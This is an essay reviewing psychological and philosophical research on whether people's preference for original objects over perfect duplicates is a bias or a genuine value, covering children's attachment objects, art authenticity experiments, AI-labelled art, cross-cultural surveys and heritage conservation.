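# Preferences for originals over perfect duplicates: bias or genuine value?

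## What does it mean to call a preference for originals a bias or a value?

Many people would rather keep an original object than take a physically identical copy. They show this preference with paintings, autographs, wedding rings and children's blankets. The psychologists and philosophers who study the preference disagree about whether it is a mistake.

Suppose a woman owns the watch her late father wore. A stranger offers to swap it for a perfect duplicate, and she refuses until he adds more than $400 in cash.

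A perfect duplicate is a copy that matches the original in every present physical property and differs only in its history. The two watches have the same scratches and lose the same few seconds a week, and a dealer who knew nothing about the family would pay the same for either. Nobody can build a copy that good, but imagining one removes every ordinary reason for wanting one watch over the other, so any reason that remains has to do with the past. Khalidi and Mugg (2014), in *The inherent bias in positing an inherence heuristic*, separate the intrinsic features of a thing, which it would keep if nothing else existed, from extrinsic ones such as being somebody's favourite toy or dating from 2010. The two watches share every intrinsic feature. The woman charges the $400 for one extrinsic fact, that her father wore this watch and never wore the other.

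Children behave a little like her. The psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom, in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), found young children less willing to accept an identical replacement for an attachment object than for a favourite toy. The two have since disagreed about this sort of preference. Bloom, in an essay on luxury goods that Boing Boing (2015) excerpted, holds that people respond to what they believe are objects' deeper properties, including their histories, and he treats the resulting pleasure as a respectable reason to want a thing. Hood, replying to Bloom in the Boston Review, calls the preference a bias. Because they ran the experiment together, it can't be the source of their disagreement.

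Part of the disagreement is verbal. Psychologists often call any steady lean in judgement a bias, whether or not they think people should correct it. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when it could be replaced by something more valuable. If a bias is only a lean, the woman obviously has one and there is nothing to argue about. For there to be a real dispute, "bias" must have a narrower sense, in which it is an influence on choice that rests on a false belief or faulty processing and that the chooser would have reason to disown.

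### Essences of kinds and essences of single things

Psychologists most often explain the preference for originals by psychological essentialism, the tendency to think that things have a hidden inner nature that makes them what they are. In *Childhood Essentialism*, Susan Gelman treats essentialism as a claim about what people believe, which leaves open whether things really have such natures, so someone can be an essentialist about tigers whether or not tigers have essences.

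Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony gave the standard formulation in 1989, when they described the essence as a "placeholder". People believe a category has some essence without knowing what it is. Rakoczy and Cacchione (2017) give tigers, elms and gold as examples. We assume some deep "tiger-ness" makes an animal a tiger, and when we have to explain what that is, we defer to zoologists or trust that somebody will find out one day.

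People can believe that a thing has an essence without knowing what the essence is, so researchers have to infer the belief from other judgements. Gelman compares this to the way astronomers infer an unseen planet from its pull on a nearby star. An experimenter might tell a child about a porcupine that somebody has altered to look like a cactus, and ask what it is now. Another story might describe a newborn rabbit that is raised by monkeys and never meets another rabbit, and the child has to guess whether it will grow up wanting carrots or a banana. By the age of four or five, children tend to answer that the porcupine is still a porcupine and that the rabbit will want carrots.

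These tasks all concern kind essence, the nature that all members of a category supposedly share. Kind essence can't explain why the woman prefers the original watch, because if watches have one, the duplicate has it too. She seems to value something closer to an individual essence, the nature that supposedly makes one particular thing that very thing.

Gelman later extended her work from kinds to individual objects. In *Artifacts and Essentialism* (2013), she argues that people's concepts of individual objects include the object's history, which nobody can see. The *Mona Lisa* is authentic because of its provenance, and a tattered blanket may be precious because it was one's own in childhood. She adds that people sometimes think an object's history has causal effects on it, much as they think an animal's essence shapes the animal.

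Only one of those two ideas looks like an error. The father wore this watch, and that is as real a fact about it as its weight, though no instrument could detect it. The idea that his wearing it left something in the watch beyond the scratches and the dulled crystal is false in the case as described, since the duplicate has every physical trace that the original has. Much of the disagreement about the woman comes down to which of these ideas her $400 depends on.

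Gelman calls essentialism a cognitive bias, but the errors she lists are about kinds. People treat races as biological categories with sharp boundaries, which they are not, or suppose that every member of a species shares some identical inner property, when the differences between species hold at the level of interbreeding populations. She describes kind essentialism as assuming that the category "dogs" is as real as Fido, a comparison that works only because nobody disputes that Fido exists. Like Fido, the watch the father wore is a particular object, and the woman needs no theory of essences to know that. It would take a further argument to show that she is making a mistake because people make mistakes about kinds.

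### Four readings of one refusal

On the least flattering reading, she refuses because she falsely believes, perhaps without ever putting it into words, that something of her father is in the watch. Hood comes closest to holding this view about people in general. He explains the preference for originals by an intuition that some underlying property gives an object its identity, and he thinks many people also have a notion of contagion, in which contact passes something of a person into a thing. *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, described the same mechanism, in which touching an item of clothing can seem to transfer some of its previous owner's essence. Researchers offered this explanation for the children too. The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* suggests that a child may think the blanket has a unique property or "essence".

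Part of Hood's evidence for contagion in adults is that collectors don't want their celebrity keepsakes washed. He also compares a biography of Hitler that details his crimes with a cookbook that Hitler used. If our reactions were only a matter of association, he reasons, the biography should repel us more, but he suspects that most people would find the cookbook worse to hold. He is probably right, but a person could recoil from the cookbook because of the true fact that Hitler handled it, without supposing that anything of Hitler is still on the pages. The example is evidence against mere association, but it leaves open whether people believe in a residue or simply care about the past. Hood says that contagion operates in many of us, "though not all".

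Suppose instead that the woman knows the watch contains nothing but gears. Her price could still come from a faulty process, much as a visual illusion persists even when you know it is one. Hood reports a suggestion from Paul Rozin, who pioneered psychological research on contagion, that our unease about objects bad people have touched may be left over from a defence against disease and arise even where there is nothing to catch. Another candidate is the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more merely because one owns it. Gelman warns against confusing this with attachment. A child may love a blanket for its texture, or because it was a birthday present, and an experimenter has to rule out all such reasons, leaving only ownership, to demonstrate an endowment effect. One could test the woman by asking what she would charge for a watch she bought last week. If she would also want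 $400 more for that watch than for a duplicate, the premium has nothing to do with her father.

The processing-error reading also requires that she have reason to disown the influence, a condition people tend to skip. The philosopher Richard Chappell accepts the first condition but hesitates at the second. On his blog Philosophy, et cetera (2008), he notes that we would not wish for a world in which we had even better relationships with completely different people, and concludes that love and attachment "distort our preferences" in ways that are fortunate even if not strictly rational. Though he is writing about loved ones, the point extends easily to watches. If the woman agrees that her attachment is a fortunate distortion, she has been shown a departure from some standard of rationality but given no reason to want rid of it, so on the narrow definition it isn't yet a bias.

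On the remaining readings, she makes no error. She might have a basic preference, one she holds for its own sake and doesn't derive from any further belief. She wants the watch her father wore, much as someone might simply like living near the sea. Such a preference is neither true nor false. She can still be wrong about which watch satisfies it, for example if a jeweller mixed up two watches years ago, but that mistake wouldn't change what she wants. Will Wilkinson, another respondent to Bloom, comes close to this position when he describes the value of a child's old baby shoes as idiosyncratic and "authentically personal". He sees no need to look for a hidden property that would justify it.

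It is hard to be sure that a preference is basic. Another contributor to the Boston Review forum keeps their dead father's slide rule on the desk. It has no status and little use, but having it there makes the writer feel closer to him. If the writer wants the slide rule only for that feeling, the preference isn't basic, because it derives from the belief that the slide rule produces closeness. That belief may well be true, so it doesn't follow that the preference is a bias.

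On this last reading, the watch has real value because of its past, and her refusal is a correct response to that value, as anger can be a correct response to an insult. Cohen is the philosopher most associated with this view. He thinks a person can value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, or for its special relation to herself, and the watch could qualify on either ground. As Bader (2013) explains in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, Cohen doesn't treat the reason to keep things as absolute. A good enough replacement can outweigh it, so a woman who gives in somewhere above $400 is not a counterexample. Others reach a similar verdict by different routes. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that historical significance can itself be taken as a source of final value, the value a thing has for its own sake. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms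 about the Valuable*, distinguishes three ways to justify keeping an existing thing when something equal or better could replace it. Chappell is unpersuaded by Cohen and suspects him of treating a bias as a principle.

The false-belief and processing-error readings make her refusal a bias. The other two make it a value, but in different senses of the word. The difference matters for her brother, who had the same father but would swap the watch for the duplicate and $5. If it is only a matter of what each of them prefers, neither is mistaken. If the watch has real value, and especially if some of that value comes from the special relation of father and child, he may be missing something that she sees.

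The $400 may also have more than one explanation. She could owe $100 of it to a half-belief that some of him is in the watch, and the rest to caring about the past. A verdict on her wouldn't settle other cases either. Wilkinson complains that Bloom lumps together baby shoes, a golf club that belonged to President Kennedy and a new luxury watch, and the owner of the slide rule asks why anyone should think such histories are alike. The complaint is fair, because wanting Kennedy's golf club may have a lot to do with his fame, and wanting a new Rolex with what other people will think. The father's watch has neither complication, so it is a useful example but a poor basis for conclusions about handbags.

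### Acting on her behalf

The woman herself may never need to answer the question, since she can keep the watch without giving reasons. But it matters in practice once someone else has to decide for her. Suppose she can't be reached, a friend is managing her affairs, and someone offers the perfect duplicate plus $300 for the watch, in an offer that expires tonight. The friend knows that she has turned down $300 before and that she would accept $450. These facts fit all four readings equally well. Anyone who tries to learn what people value from their choices faces the same difficulty.

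If the refusal rests on a false belief, the friend has some case for taking the money, because she would have taken it herself had she known there was nothing in the watch. It would be better still to tell her and see whether her price falls. If the refusal comes from a processing error, telling her may not help, because the error can persist even when she knows about it. The friend would then have to judge whether she would thank him for bypassing it. If the refusal reflects a basic preference, he should turn the offer down, because $300 is less than $400.

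He should also turn it down if the watch has real value, but then his reason doesn't depend entirely on her wishes. Suppose she had sent a message the week before saying that she no longer cared about the watch and he could do as he liked with it. On the basic-preference reading he would then be free to sell, but on the real-value reading he might still hesitate and wonder whether she had stopped seeing value that the watch still had. He could even think that $400 had been too low all along, which makes no sense if her preference is the only thing to get right.

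The two possible mistakes are not equally serious. If he keeps the watch and her attachment turns out to be a bias, she misses out on $300 but can probably find another buyer. If he sells it and her attachment was a value, the stranger has the watch and she has a copy that she had already refused at that price.

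## What do people do when offered a perfect duplicate?

Psychologists have no perfect duplicates to offer, so they use a conjuring trick to convince children that an object has been duplicated, and they ask adults to imagine an exact copy and say what it is worth.

### Children and the copying machine

Hood and Bloom led children of around four and a half to believe that a machine could copy any object. According to the University of Bristol, the scientific-looking machine was really a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped in a replica. A quarter of the children refused to let it copy the toy or blanket they took to bed, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back.

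The comparison with toys that were merely favourites rules out the simplest explanations, because children who distrusted the machine or wanted to keep whatever they owned should have kept those toys too. A second experiment in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* tested children closer to seven with a personal possession of Queen Elizabeth II. The children often valued it above its copy but showed no such preference for another kind of valuable object, so they can't have thought that copies of valuable things are worth less in general.

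The preference appears even earlier. In 2016 Gelman and Natalie Davidson gave 36 three-year-olds a series of choices between an old, visibly used toy and a new one of the same type. The children tended to choose the old toy when it was their own, but not when both toys were unfamiliar. When they chose on the researcher's behalf, they did not assume that the researcher shared their attachment. The children seem to have treated the preference as personal. This fits a basic preference rather well, since a child who thought her blanket held some ingredient that made it better might be expected to think it better for everybody. But a child who believed the ingredient worked only for her would have answered the same way.

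The new toys in that study were not perfect duplicates, because they were cleaner and presumably smelled different. Gelman and Echelbarger (2019), in *Children, Object Value, and Persuasion*, quote a parenting website that tells parents to buy an identical spare early and keep switching the two, because otherwise the spare won't "smell or feel the same". A child who wants the old blanket for its smell isn't choosing it for its history.

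However, children can track an object's history even when it leaves nothing to see or smell. Gelman and Echelbarger describe an experiment in which four- and five-year-olds met two identical Winnie-the-Pooh dolls. One doll was in the room while the child drew a picture, and the other arrived afterwards. The children said the second doll didn't know what they had drawn. Nobody asked which doll they liked better, so this shows only that children distinguish identical objects by where they have been, which they must do before they can prefer one for its past.

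### Five explanations for the price of a painting

George Newman, a psychologist then at Yale, and Bloom ran five experiments for *Art and authenticity* (2012) in which adults read about an original object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and a duplicate of it. Newman and Bloom considered two explanations for the high value of original art. The first is performance, meaning that a painting is the end point of a creative act and a copyist performs a different and lesser act. The second is contact, meaning contagion from the artist's own hands.

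People may prize originals because there is only one of each, or because they know originals resell for more. In *The Mind in the Object*, Kreuzbauer, King and Basu (2015) propose instead that people value an object because its maker has fixed one particular expression in it.

Which of these explanations is correct affects whether the preference looks like a bias. Someone who pays more for an original because it will resell for more is acting sensibly and has no preference for originals as such. Of the other explanations, contact is the most likely to involve a false belief, though whether learning this should change anyone's mind is a separate question.

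*The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) describes the experiment that best supports the performance explanation. Newman and Bloom showed 180 people two paintings of the same covered bridge, both actually by Jim Rilko. Half the participants read that two artists had painted the scene by coincidence. The rest read that one artist had deliberately copied the other's painting. Everyone read that only one of each painting existed.

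People who read that two similar paintings by different artists matched by coincidence gave them similar values. Those who read that one artist had copied the other valued the copy especially low and the first painting especially high. In both stories, each artist handled their own canvas and each canvas was one of a kind, so neither contact nor uniqueness explains the difference. In *The duality of art*, Newman (2013) takes this to mean that people are sensitive to what was in the artist's mind.

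The experiment has two weaknesses. The paintings were similar but not identical, so it tests attitudes to copying more than attitudes to perfect duplicates. The copying story also implies that another artist thought the first painting worth imitating, which may be partly why participants valued it so highly.

The case that physical contact with the artist adds value rests on comparisons in which the creative idea stays the same. Newman reports that people valued an authorised reproduction by the artist's assistant at substantially less than one by the artist, although the artist had designed both. In the last of five experiments, 256 people read about either a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. They valued the bronze much more highly if the sculptor had worked with his hands than if he had used machinery, though Newman says that the total effort was the same. The difference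 was far smaller for the furniture. Newman connects this with older work on contagion, including the finding that people are unwilling to wear a sweater Hitler has touched. But if touch leaves something of a person behind, it is odd that a craftsman's touch adds so little value to furniture. Newman and Bloom answer that people have a folk theory specific to art. That may well be right, but it means that touch alone doesn't explain the results.

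In the same experiment, some participants read that there was one bronze and others that there were 100. The sculptor's touch mattered much more when there was only one. So scarcity makes some difference, at least by magnifying the effect of touch. But it can't fully explain the preference for originals, because the two bridge paintings were equally scarce under both descriptions.

Resale price is harder to rule out as an explanation. Anybody who knows a little about the art market would mark down a copy, or a bronze that the sculptor barely handled, whatever their own taste. In *The Vanity of Small Differences*, Liao, Meskin and Fletcher (2020) object to Newman and Bloom that people who estimate a work's price may be guessing what others would pay. Jarrett's reply to this sort of objection is that somebody has to want originals before the market can reward them. That is true of the market,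 but any given participant may be reporting what other people want without wanting originals themselves. The evidence from children is better here, because a child who won't swap an old blanket is unlikely to be thinking of its resale value.

Liao and colleagues asked about artistic quality rather than price. They had 286 visitors to a Grayson Perry exhibition in Leeds and 199 people online in the United States rate the quality of six of his tapestries. Perry had designed the tapestries on a computer, and a manufacturer in Flanders had woven eight copies of each on computer-operated looms. Participants also rated how rare they thought the tapestries were, and how far they agreed that each one "contains the true essence of Grayson Perry" and with similar statements. On seven-point scales, each extra point of agreement about essence was associated with a quality rating nearly a quarter of a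 point higher, both in the museum and online. Each extra point of perceived rarity was associated with a quality rating about 0.4 of a point higher online, but the link in the museum was too weak to distinguish from chance.

This suggests that something besides price is involved, since nobody asked about price. It is weaker evidence for contact than it looks. The researchers had meant to run an experiment, telling half the participants about the looms and the eight copies before the ratings and the other half afterwards. The timing made little difference to what people said about essence or rarity, so the researchers relied on correlations instead. Those are hard to interpret, because a visitor who loves a tapestry will probably agree with most flattering statements about it. The museum visitors who had just read about the looms still averaged 4.9 out of 7 on the essence statements, so whatever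 they thought the tapestries had got from Perry, it is unlikely to have come through his physical touch.

That result is easier to explain by human expression. Kreuzbauer and colleagues say that the object must express something and that people must also see the maker as controlling how that one expression became this one object. Their example is *Soda Can*, a marble sculpture by Robin Antar in the shape of an empty can. If Antar made three different clay models and had machines carve each one into its own block of marble, there would be no loss of value on their account. If she made one clay model and a machine carved it three times, the value should drop, because three blocks would share a single act of expression. Contact would not explain a difference, because she would have touched none of the marble in either case.

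They separate expression from uniqueness with another imagined case, a computer program that produces new Mondrian motifs while Mondrian is still alive. Its motifs would be as distinctive as his, and even an expert couldn't tell the two sets apart, but most people would presumably value the program's less.

In six experiments, Kreuzbauer and colleagues had people rate objects that varied in purpose (symbolic, functional or aesthetic), in how someone had made them, and in whether the symbolic content came from a person or from software. The pattern they expected appeared only for symbolic objects, and they conclude that uniqueness, scarcity, touch and creative performance can't explain it. That conclusion seems safer for scarcity and touch than for performance, because "control over a one-off expression" is close to Newman and Bloom's "unique creative act". The main addition is that the act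 has to end up in one particular object.

None of this work on art transfers easily to the watch in the last section. The father didn't make it, so it holds no performance or expression of his. Kreuzbauer and colleagues set aside childhood toys and President Kennedy's briefcase, which they think people value through association. Contact does apply to the watch, but people also rate originals above duplicates when no valued person has touched them. In *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, both Americans and Indians did so with dinosaur bones and moon rocks. The preference for originals may well be several different preferences.

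### Whether the copy is the same thing

A person might refuse a copy because it is worth less, or because it isn't the thing they had. *Are artworks more like people than artifacts* (Newman, Bartels and Smith, 2014) examines the second reason. In the smaller of its two studies, as described in Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People*, 37 undergraduates read about a college student who makes either an artwork or a tool. The student, or another person with his agreement, then makes an exact duplicate, and the original is destroyed. Participants were less willing to count the duplicate as a continuation of the original when it was an artwork than when it was a tool. They were more willing to do so if the student had made the duplicate himself.

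In the larger study, 303 adults read about a painting called *Dawn*. Mould damages it, a gallery hires another artist to duplicate it, and the original is destroyed. Participants judged whether the new painting was *Dawn*. The researchers varied three things about the original: whether the artist painted it himself or an assistant did, whether the design was his own or another artist's, and whether he thought it one of his finest achievements or a sell-out job for a hotel lobby. Only the first had a strong effect. People were more inclined to say that the duplicate was not the same painting if the artist had painted the original himself.

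This result is hard to explain by performance, because the original should be a lesser creative act if somebody else thought up the design, yet that made little difference. It doesn't contradict the bridge experiment, in which Newman and Bloom asked about value rather than whether the duplicate was the same object. People can answer those questions differently. Someone could say that the new painting isn't *Dawn* and still be content to hang it on the wall, or could accept a recast tool as "the same tool" and still be sorry to have lost the old one.

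In written explanations of their choices, one participant said, "It is a copy, it has no soul," and another mentioned that the artist's hands had never touched it. These remarks are about as close as the adult evidence comes to the false belief that Hood has in mind, but it is hard to know how literally to take them. People say that a chain restaurant has no soul without believing that other restaurants have one, and a person who says that an artist "poured his heart and soul" into a painting may only mean that he worked hard on it and cared how it came out. Participants don't seem to have been asked whether they meant their remarks literally.

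### Works with the label "made by AI"

More recent experiments keep the object the same and change what people are told about its maker. *Where does the bias begin* (2026) showed 65 people pairs of paintings, one labelled as made by a human and the other as made by AI. AI had made all of them, and the study swapped the labels between groups so that each painting appeared equally often under both. Any consistent difference in liking must therefore come from the labels.

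The review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (2025) covers other studies built on the same idea and concludes that information about the creator affects how much people appreciate an image, to the disadvantage of AI. In *Made in the Image of the Creator*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) similarly summarise audience research as showing that people are generally bad at telling AI work from human work, but feel more negatively about a work once they suspect or learn that AI made it.

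Several of the explanations for valuing originals predict that people will value AI art less. In 2015, Kreuzbauer and colleagues imagined a program that paints Mondrians, and such a program is now more or less a product. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* (2026) attributes the lower value of AI art to a broken chain of contact, effort and visible marks of the hand. Like the preference for originals, this effect shows that people care how a thing came about even when they can't see any difference.

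The preference for pictures labelled "human" over those labelled "AI" is a different effect from the preference for originals over duplicates. These studies vary the stated origin of a single picture rather than comparing an original with a copy, and an AI image can be the first and only one of its kind. The label also identifies only the type of maker, so a viewer who prefers "human" work would presumably be satisfied with any competent human, whereas the woman with the watch wants the one that belonged to a particular man. The "AI" label also raises suspicions of cheating or low effort. Carson and colleagues cite studies in which moral disgust helps to explain the lower ratings, but people don't feel moral disgust at a replica teddy bear. Finally, participants who liked a painting better under the "human" label were misled about its origin, whereas the woman knows which watch is the original.

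Carson and colleagues' own studies are even further from the duplicate case. They asked 651 people across three studies to recall a creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, and to rate how each had felt. In the second study, participants rated their authenticity, the sense of having been themselves while creating, at 6.21 out of 7 for work made alone and 4.97 for work made with AI. The gap in how much love they thought the work contained was larger, 5.60 against 3.92. However, the works were different, and the third study tried to raise or lower the feeling of love directly but did not succeed. The result is still interesting because makers know the history of their work at first hand and don't have to guess it from a label.

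### Imaginary money and doubtful copies

Most of the adult evidence consists of what people say an imaginary object is worth. Nobody in Newman and Bloom's scenarios paid for anything. The National Arts Program's *Giving Meaning to 'Art'* mentions Newman's analysis of real purchases, at auctions of John F. Kennedy's and Marilyn Monroe's belongings. Prices were related to how much people thought the famous owner had used or touched an item. But the auctions didn't offer perfect duplicates alongside the originals, and bidders had good reason to consider resale value.

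The children in the copying study had something real at stake, but they may not have believed that the copy was perfect. Hood told the Guardian that we would still prefer the original if a machine could copy a favourite object "down to the atomic level". The experiment doesn't quite establish that prediction. A child who thinks the machine probably works but might ruin things has more to lose by putting in the bedtime blanket than by putting in an ordinary toy. The same small doubt would therefore produce more refusals for the blanket, even if essences and history played no part.

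Adults, too, can doubt that a duplicate is exact, even when the experimenter's story says it is, because they have often seen copies that turned out to be worse. Suppose someone would pay $1,000 for a painting, doesn't care whether it is the original, and thinks there is a one in five chance that the "exact" copy is really a poor one worth $100. She should offer $820 for the copy. An experimenter who saw only the $180 discount would wrongly conclude that she prefers originals.

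Doubt that the copy is perfect can't easily explain everything. It should lower the value of copied furniture as well as copied art, and people were much more willing to accept a remade tool as the same object than a remade artwork. But they may think a tiny flaw ruins a painting and doesn't matter in a hammer. An experimenter could test this by asking participants afterwards whether they believed the two objects matched, and checking whether those who did still wanted the original. It would also help to use adults' own keepsakes, which none of these experiments with adults did. They mostly used strangers' paintings and bronzes.

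## Do people everywhere value originals over copies?

Psychologists have mostly asked North Americans about perfect duplicates, so the preference for originals could be specific to some cultures. That may seem to make it more likely to be a mistake than a universal preference would be.

### A sweater in two countries

Nathalia Gjersoe, Newman, Vladimir Chituc and Hood compared Americans with Indians in *Individualism and the Extended-Self*. They expected a difference because the United States scores at the top of international measures of individualism, while India tends to score towards the collectivist end. If people value a celebrity's belongings as extensions of a unique person, they should value them less in cultures that put less weight on individuals.

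The researchers recruited 241 adults through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person imagined that physicists had built a machine that makes exact copies, and considered one object: a famous artist's painting, one of President Kennedy's sweaters, a dinosaur bone or a moon rock. Participants learned the original's market price and estimated the worth of the original and the copy on a slider from zero to that price. They also said how much they would like to own the item and whether it belonged in a museum. The researchers averaged the three answers into a score out of 100.

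| Object | US, original | US, duplicate | India, original | India, duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 75.8 | 38.5 | 69.9 | 57.0 |
| Kennedy's sweater | 78.5 | 28.6 | 59.9 | 49.1 |
| Dinosaur bone | 83.6 | 43.9 | 73.0 | 45.0 |
| Moon rock | 79.8 | 49.0 | 76.0 | 44.0 |

Americans rated the original sweater 50 points above its copy. Indians rated it 11 points higher, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups clearly preferred the original painting, but the American gap was about three times as large. Results for the moon rock were almost identical in the two countries. The Indian gap for the dinosaur bone was 12 points smaller than the American one. That could easily be chance, but with only about 30 people in each group, the study could also have missed a real difference of that size.

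Gjersoe and colleagues repeated the study with 609 new respondents. They replaced Kennedy with each respondent's favourite living celebrity, in case Indians didn't know or care about Kennedy, and priced every original at $10,000. This time, Indians valued the original sweater significantly more than its copy. The gap between original and copy was still larger among Americans for the sweater and the painting, and again didn't differ significantly between the countries for the bone or the rock. So Indians do seem to prefer the original sweater, but less strongly than Americans do. Hood's summary in *How does the psychology of ownership differ between Western and Eastern cultures?* (The Psychologist, 2014) is a little misleading, because he reports that Eastern adults saw no significant difference, which was true only in the first study.

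In the first study, the two groups disagreed about the copies at least as much as about the originals. Indians rated the original painting 6 points lower than Americans did, but they rated its copy 18 points higher. This doesn't quite fit the researchers' explanation. If Indians cared less about objects connected with particular people, we would expect them mainly to rate the original lower. Perhaps Americans see a copied painting as close to a fake, while Indians see it as a good painting.

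The prices were in dollars, and a dollar buys much more in India. Gjersoe and colleagues reply that this should have distorted the answers about moon rocks too. Another worry is that many Indian respondents answered carelessly. Meyer, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Essentialist Beliefs About Bodily Transplants in the United States and India*, recruited from the same website and discarded 68 Indian surveys for failed attention checks, compared with four American ones. Gjersoe's team mention no such checks. But careless answers would shrink the gap between original and copy for every object, and the Indian gap for the moon rock was as large as the American one.

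The individualism explanation is weaker, because the researchers inferred how individualist respondents were from their nationality instead of measuring it, and the United States and India differ in many other ways. Traders in celebrity memorabilia told the researchers that interest in it is not yet as strong in Eastern countries, so the Americans may partly have been guessing at resale value, as people may do with art. In the first study, people's desire to own the objects correlated with the prices they gave, which is some evidence against this, but the second study asked only about money. The respondents were also all online workers from two countries, so they may not represent people everywhere.

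### Believing in essences and paying for them

Indians pay a smaller premium for a celebrity's sweater, but Meyer's transplant studies suggest that they believe no less strongly that something of the celebrity is in it. That would count against the theory that people pay the premium because of this belief.

Meyer and colleagues asked people in India and the United States to imagine receiving a heart, a blood transfusion or a DNA transplant from various donors, including a philanthropist, a murderer and a pig. They counted an answer as essentialist if the respondent expected to become more like the donor in personality or behaviour, or to have better or worse luck. Disgust alone didn't count, since a person can be disgusted by a murderer's heart without expecting it to make them violent. In both countries, people expected more change from donors unlike themselves. When respondents explained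 their answers in their own words, 52% of Indians and 35% of Americans gave at least one essentialist explanation, such as "The cruel murderer's qualities will come to me". Neither group expected a gift of money to carry the giver's traits.

The last of the four studies included a second-hand pacemaker, the closest thing in this research to the father's watch because it is a manufactured object that has spent a long time with one person. Respondents rated how possible it was that their personality or behaviour would come to resemble the donor's. Americans averaged about 8% for a heart and 3% for a pacemaker or a skin graft. Indians averaged about 24% for each of the three.

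Meyer and colleagues warn against comparing the 24% directly with the 8% or the 3%, because Indian respondents tended to give higher ratings whatever the question. They compare the patterns instead and conclude that Indians essentialize more kinds of transfer. That conclusion is also a bit shaky, because in the money study, where neither group seemed to expect any transfer, the Indian average was still about 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, a quarter of the way up. Some of the 24% for the pacemaker may therefore reflect how these respondents use scales. When the researchers corrected for this in the earlier studies, the two countries no longer differed over human donors, although Indians still expected more change from animal organs. I would conclude only that Indians seem to believe in such transfers at least as much as Americans do.

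Gjersoe and colleagues argue that weak contagion beliefs can't explain their Indian results, citing the transplant studies and evidence that Hindu children in India are more sensitive to contagion than American children. If they are right, believing in contagion isn't enough to make people pay for originals. Something else must also be needed, perhaps caring about particular individuals, which is not a false belief.

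Hood suggests another explanation in The Psychologist, that Eastern worries about contagion are mainly about bad influences, whereas a celebrity's sweater attracts buyers because of a good one. The transplant data offer little support for this. Indian respondents thought good donors slightly more likely than bad ones to pass on their personality (26% against 23%). They felt more contaminated by the bad donors, but Americans showed both patterns too, so neither explains why the countries differ over sweaters.

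This evidence calls for caution mainly because different people answered the two sets of questions, and beliefs about hearts may not apply to sweaters. Western consumers who are more sensitive to contagion are also keener to own the belongings of celebrities they admire, so belief in contagion probably has some effect on how much they want originals. A better test would ask the same Indians and Americans whether wearing the sweater would change them and how much more they would pay for it than for a copy.

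### Buildings that people rebuild

The Ise Shrine in Japan seems a clear case of people not minding the loss of an original. Its builders have replaced it every 20 years since the medieval period, to symbolize the cycle of death and rebirth. Hein and Foster mention it in *Understanding Authenticity in Chinese Cultural Heritage* alongside China's wooden Sakyamuni Pagoda, which has been repaired so often that hardly any of its original timber remains. Conservators of the Parthenon, by contrast, have left the roof collapsed and the marble bare, although the Greeks painted its friezes in bright colours.

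International conservation rules long favoured authenticity based on original material, like the Parthenon's. The 1994 Nara Document on Authenticity rejected fixed criteria and asked people to judge each site within its own culture. In 2013 UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, accepted the pagoda as authentic. Its evaluators reasoned that the building had kept its form, location and kinds of material, and that inscriptions recorded the repairs.

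But a new shrine at Ise differs from a mere duplicate because the worshippers' community built it to continue the same practice, which makes it part of the history they care about. If a developer put up an identical shrine in a theme park, pilgrims would presumably not treat the two as interchangeable. Ise shows that people can value a building's past without caring much about its original timber, which is different from not caring about originals.

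The philosopher Byung-Chul Han claims that the Chinese value exact reproductions as much as originals. In a passage quoted in *An original by any other name* (2018), he distinguishes these reproductions, called *fuzhipin*, from *fangzhipin*, which are obvious imitations such as museum-shop models. He says that the Chinese often send *fuzhipin* abroad and feel insulted when Western museums reject them. In *Shanzhai*, he even claims that the Far East is unfamiliar with notions such as the original.

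Han's claim implies that most people in China would happily accept a perfect duplicate, but the vocabulary he cites doesn't establish this. *Fuzhipin* may have no negative connotations, but neither does the English word "replica", and English speakers still prefer originals. Historical evidence also counts against the broad version of his claim. According to Hein and Foster, by the Tang period at the latest Chinese connoisseurs were arguing over who had really painted pictures signed with famous names, and the bibliographer Liu Xiang was noting false attributions of authorship in the first century BCE. Later scholars developed a whole discipline of "authentication studies". Song dynasty scholars did have replicas of ancient bronzes made for reconstructed rituals, and cared more about the ritual than about the age of the metal, but they still distinguished old from new.

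Hein and Foster call the contrast between Eastern and Western attitudes a false dichotomy. Gao and Jones, in *Authenticity and Heritage Conservation*, reach a similar view by comparing China with Scotland. At Glasgow Cathedral, masons replaced more of the historic stone than conservators would usually allow, to keep the building watertight for worshippers and tourists. At Mount Taishan in China, by contrast, conservators diverted a stream to save the original characters of a Buddhist scripture carved into its bed. The scripture had been carved there so that the water would run over the words, as if reading them, and eventually wear them away.

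### Which boat is the original?

A much larger survey, reported in *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle* by Rose, Machery and colleagues, asked 2,722 people in 22 countries to choose between continuity and original material. In its version of the ancient puzzle, John built a rowboat called Drifter thirty years ago and has since replaced every plank. He kept the old planks, and last month he assembled them into a second boat to the same plan. Respondents said which boat was Drifter.

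Of the 2,426 participants who understood the story, 64% chose the boat that John had gradually repaired. The figure was 82% in Italy and 50% in Mongolia. Among the Nasa, an indigenous people of Colombia, 71% chose the boat made of the old planks. The American, Chinese and Japanese samples all leaned towards the repaired boat, which doesn't fit the idea that Westerners care about original material and East Asians about form. Whichever boat people chose, their average confidence was about 79 out of 100.

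Rose and colleagues conclude that the Ship of Theseus story is a genuine puzzle, because people care about continuity of both form and matter, and the two support opposite answers. In *How to Test the Ship of Theseus* (2020), Marta Campdelacreu and colleagues reply that the data don't bear on whether it is a puzzle. According to the summary in *Two Ships of Theseus*, they object that the survey found people disagreeing with one another, not individuals who felt torn. They seem to be right about that, but a comparison of cultures depends on disagreement between people.

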